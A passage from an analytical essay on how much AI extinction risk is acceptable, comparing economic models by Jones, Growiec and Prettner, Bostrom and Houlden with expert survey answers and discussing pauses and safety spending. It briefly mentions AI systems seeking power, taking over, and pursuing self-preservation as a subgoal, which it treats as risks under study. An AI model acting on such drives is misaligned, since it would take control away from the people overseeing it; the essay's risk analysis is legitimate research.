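With γ at 2, even infinite wealth justifies a risk of only 7.1%. The value of a year with consumption *c* is then 7 − 1/*c*, where today's consumption is 1. A year is worth 6 today and never more than 7, however rich people become. If consumption would otherwise stay at today's level, that gain would justify a one-in-seven risk of losing everything. But ordinary growth would deliver half of it anyway, so the acceptable risk is one in fourteen.

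Unless γ is close to 1, the prospect of longer lives justifies much more risk than the prospect of greater wealth. In the model, a second century of life is worth as much as the first, so the value of living longer has no ceiling like the one on the value of wealth. When γ is 2, halving the death rate through better medicine raises the acceptable risk from 4.9% to 29%.

Giving more weight to the distant future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With infinite consumption and γ at 2, Jones finds that the extra weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if lives stay the same length, because extinction would destroy more of what people value. If lives double in length, the extra weight raises it from 30% to 91%, because all future generations would live longer too.

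### Comparing the thresholds with the 5% median

The median answer of 5% is almost exactly at Jones's threshold for 10% growth when γ is 2. It is over twice the threshold when γ is 3, a seventh of the threshold when γ is near 1, and far below every threshold that includes longer lives. Two people who both accept the 5% figure could therefore disagree about whether to build HLMI.

Each threshold also implies a weight for extinction. If the highest acceptable risk is δ, extinction is (1 − δ)/δ times as bad as success is good, or about 19 times as bad at a threshold of 4.9% and 2.4 times at 29%. If success counts as "extremely good", with a weight of +2, the weights for extinction are about −39 and −5. The respondent in the worked example has a break-even weight of −17, so HLMI would be worth the risk for that person only if it also lengthened lives.

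This comparison is rough, partly because "extremely bad" covers more than extinction. Jones's second model also has only two outcomes, while the respondent gives 30% to "neutral" and "on balance bad". If those outcomes are no better than a world without AI, the chance of the reward is only 65%, and the threshold at γ = 2 drops from 4.9% to 3.3%. When the model includes longer lives, the threshold drops only from 29% to 27%.

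Jones also assumes that a 10% chance of everyone dying is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person has the same chance of dying either way. Jones acknowledges that many people feel extinction is worse, which would justify lower thresholds.

### Why other models give such different answers

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use a similar calculation but get much lower thresholds when γ is above 1. They assume that consumption would grow by 1.75% a year without an AI takeover and by 30% after a successful one. If they discount the future by 3% a year, the acceptable risk of immediate extinction is 45% with γ at 1, about 0.28% with γ at 1.5 and about 0.001% with γ at 2. (A sentence in their text gives the second figure as 0.0028%, but their table shows a probability of 0.0028.)

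Their low thresholds come mostly from how they value life at today's standard of living. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the amount at which life would have no value, so growth can add almost nothing to the value of life once γ is above 1. With γ at 1.5, a year of life is worth about 430 times annual consumption, compared with 6 times in Jones's model. Jones's thresholds are the better guide because his figure is based on what people pay for safety.

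The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who helped to run the first survey in 2012–13, takes almost the opposite approach. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people alive today and starts by counting their expected years of life. Without superintelligence they have about 40 years left on average. With it, Bostrom supposes that medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately increases life expectancy if

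(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

A risk close to 97% would mean almost certain death for everyone, with a small chance of enormously long lives instead. Few people would accept those odds for themselves. In the calculation, a person's thousandth extra year is worth as much as the first, and future generations have no weight. Bostrom treats it as a starting point, then considers models in which extra years gradually lose value and people can wait for AI to become safer.

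### Doubt within people and disagreement between them

These models need a single probability of catastrophe, but a survey average can hide whether respondents are individually uncertain or disagree with each other. Suppose two groups of 100 people estimate how likely HLMI is to turn out well. In the first group, everyone answers 50%. In the second, 50 people are certain it will go well and 50 are certain it will go badly. The average is 50% in both groups.

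In the first group, everyone agrees that the outcome is uncertain, so they all have a reason to prepare for both possibilities. In the second, everyone is certain and half of them must be wrong. The optimists see no need for precautions, and the pessimists see no reason to build HLMI. An outsider might learn a great deal by finding out why the two halves disagree, whereas the first group has no disagreement to investigate.

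A standard formula separates the two kinds of uncertainty. If person *i* gives an event the probability *p*ᵢ, and the average of these answers is *p*, then

*p*(1 − *p*) = average of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) + variance of the *p*ᵢ.

The first term on the right measures doubt within people, and the second measures disagreement between them. The total is 0.25 in both groups, but all of it comes from doubt in the first group and from disagreement in the second group.

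In 2023, 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremes. They were more like the first group, since none of them were certain of either result. But respondents also disagreed a great deal.

The published shares for "extremely bad" show that most of the uncertainty about catastrophe was within people rather than disagreement between them, at least in the numbers they wrote down. With a mean of 9%, the total variance is 0.09 × 0.91 = 0.082. Disagreement would be greatest if the most worried tenth had all answered either 25% or 100%, and everyone else had given the lowest answer their group allows. It would then account for about 43% of the total. If most people chose ordinary round numbers, it would account for closer to a fifth.

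### What a mixed answer may mean

Respondents may have given those numbers for different reasons. Some may have thought that the abilities that would make AI useful would also make it dangerous. Jones makes this argument, noting that AI seems most likely to threaten humanity in the futures where it could also raise living standards enormously. The forecasting panel's answers fit this view, since its experts expected both larger benefits and more catastrophes if progress was rapid.

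The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, approves of wide uncertainty but thinks a "neutral" outcome makes no sense if machines do everything better than people. But on average, respondents in 2023 gave the two extreme outcomes a combined probability of only 32%, less than the 40% they would get if all five outcomes were equally likely. The typical answer was thus much milder than a belief that HLMI will either save or destroy humanity.

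One reason may be that respondents expected gradual change. Grace and colleagues also asked how likely AI was to become vastly better than humans at all professions after HLMI arrived. The median answer was 10% within two years and 60% within thirty. For technological progress accelerating dramatically, the medians were 20% and 80%. Mowshowitz considers the 10% absurd, because a machine that does every task better than a person already seems vastly better. The thirty-year answers are harder to reconcile with a neutral long-run outcome, unless some respondents meant that large gains and large losses would cancel out.

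Respondents also had doubts about one common explanation of how a catastrophe could happen, which is that AI systems would seek power. They judged how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems would have each of eleven traits by 2043, and taking actions to gain power was the only trait with a median answer below "even chance". A researcher who thinks AI probably won't seek power, but isn't sure, could reasonably give extinction a small probability.

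Another possibility is that people had no idea and spread their probability across the categories. Complete ignorance would give each outcome 20%. Growiec and Prettner's example of "radical agnosticism" gives a similar figure by another route. They suppose a 50% chance that transformative AI arrives, a 50% chance that it then takes over, a 50% chance that its goals are wrong from the start and, if they are not, a 50% chance that it cannot correct them later. The probability of doom is then

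0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.19, or 19%.

The 2023 mean for "extremely bad" was 9%, less than half of either figure, so complete ignorance can't explain the average answer. Partition dependence may still have raised many individual answers.

People may also be unsure because they don't know the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of belief. Some saw AI as a tool that people can control, while others expected it to become an agent with drives of its own. Those who knew less about AI safety research tended to be less worried. For example, 41% of those less familiar with "scalable oversight" (supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors) agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that misbehaves, compared with 15% of those familiar with the idea.

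Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with this research than from disagreement with it. That is possible, but scepticism could also make people less likely to read the research. One central idea in it is that AIs with different goals would pursue similar subgoals, such as self-preservation. Familiarity with this idea correlated only weakly (−0.23) with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, accounting for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted responded, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme.

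In Field's survey, 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If everyone rated both statements, at least 20% agreed with both. These people could easily give catastrophe a small probability and think that others exaggerate the risk.

Mowshowitz suspects a third explanation, that researchers were trying to sound moderate and gave socially comfortable answers. A reader's comment on the same article goes further and attributes the survey's inconsistencies to emotional loyalty to one camp or another. But it is unclear which answer would be socially comfortable. 0% would be more comfortable than 5% in a department where people laugh at talk of extinction, but 5% might sound complacent in a group that works on safety. Loyalty to a camp also seems more likely to produce one-sided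 answers than mixed ones.

A survey team could test these explanations by asking the same people again a month later without showing them their earlier answers. Considered beliefs should stay about the same, while numbers made up on the spot should vary much more. The team could also tell a random half of respondents to assume that HLMI will soon become vastly more capable than people. Respondents who believe that benefits and dangers have the same cause should then give more probability to both extremes, while the assumption should make little difference to those who are only spreading their probability across the categories. To test whether politeness affects the forecasts, the team could compare anonymous answers with answers that colleagues will see.

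### Why a mixed forecast does not settle whether to slow down

Even a carefully considered forecast would not settle how fast AI should develop. It estimates the chance of catastrophe on the path a respondent expects, but a decision to slow down depends on how much slowing down would change that chance and what people would lose by waiting.

Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year, which is 0.8% of the world's population. If a successful launch would prevent all these deaths, delaying it by a year would save lives on average if the delay lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points, for example from 5% to 4%. This calculation includes only people alive today and weighs every death equally. If AI could prevent only half of those deaths, a reduction of 0.4 points would be enough. For someone who also cares about future generations,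 a far smaller reduction could justify the delay.

Two researchers who both give extinction a 5% chance could therefore disagree about a one-year delay. One may think a year of safety research would lower the risk to 3%. The other may think a less careful competitor would catch up in that time and leave the risk at 5% or higher.

In Bostrom's timing models, the best delay is usually less than ten years unless the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly. A short wait is enough if safety research progresses very fast, and waiting achieves little if it makes almost no progress. Bostrom warns that these results aren't a policy recommendation, since a badly organised pause could do more harm than good.

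*'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024), which summarizes and extends Jones's paper, adds a six-month pause to the model. The AI produces 30% growth and carries a 1% annual risk of extinction, which the pause lowers to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause is worthwhile only if extra consumption loses its value slowly and either the future counts heavily or the pause achieves the larger reduction in risk. Depending on these assumptions, the effect of the pause on the value of the future ranges from a loss of about 0.4% to a gain of 3.3%. Houlden later found an error in a separate calculation of the best length for a pause. With the error corrected, pausing is the better choice in some additional cases.

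The case for slowing AI progress also depends on when HLMI is expected. Mowshowitz argues that if HLMI will not arrive until 2047, there is little reason to slow down between 2024 and 2029, but that someone who expects it within ten years should want to. Researchers' disagreement in 2023 over the pace of progress may therefore partly reflect different expected dates for HLMI rather than different levels of worry.

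The case for spending more on safety depends less on these disagreements, because the spending doesn't require anyone to give up or postpone the benefits of AI. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. If the risk falls within the next two decades, this could justify spending 5% of GDP a year to reduce it, depending on how effective the spending is. In most of the scenarios Jones considers, at least 1% of GDP a year is justified, even with no weight given to future generations.
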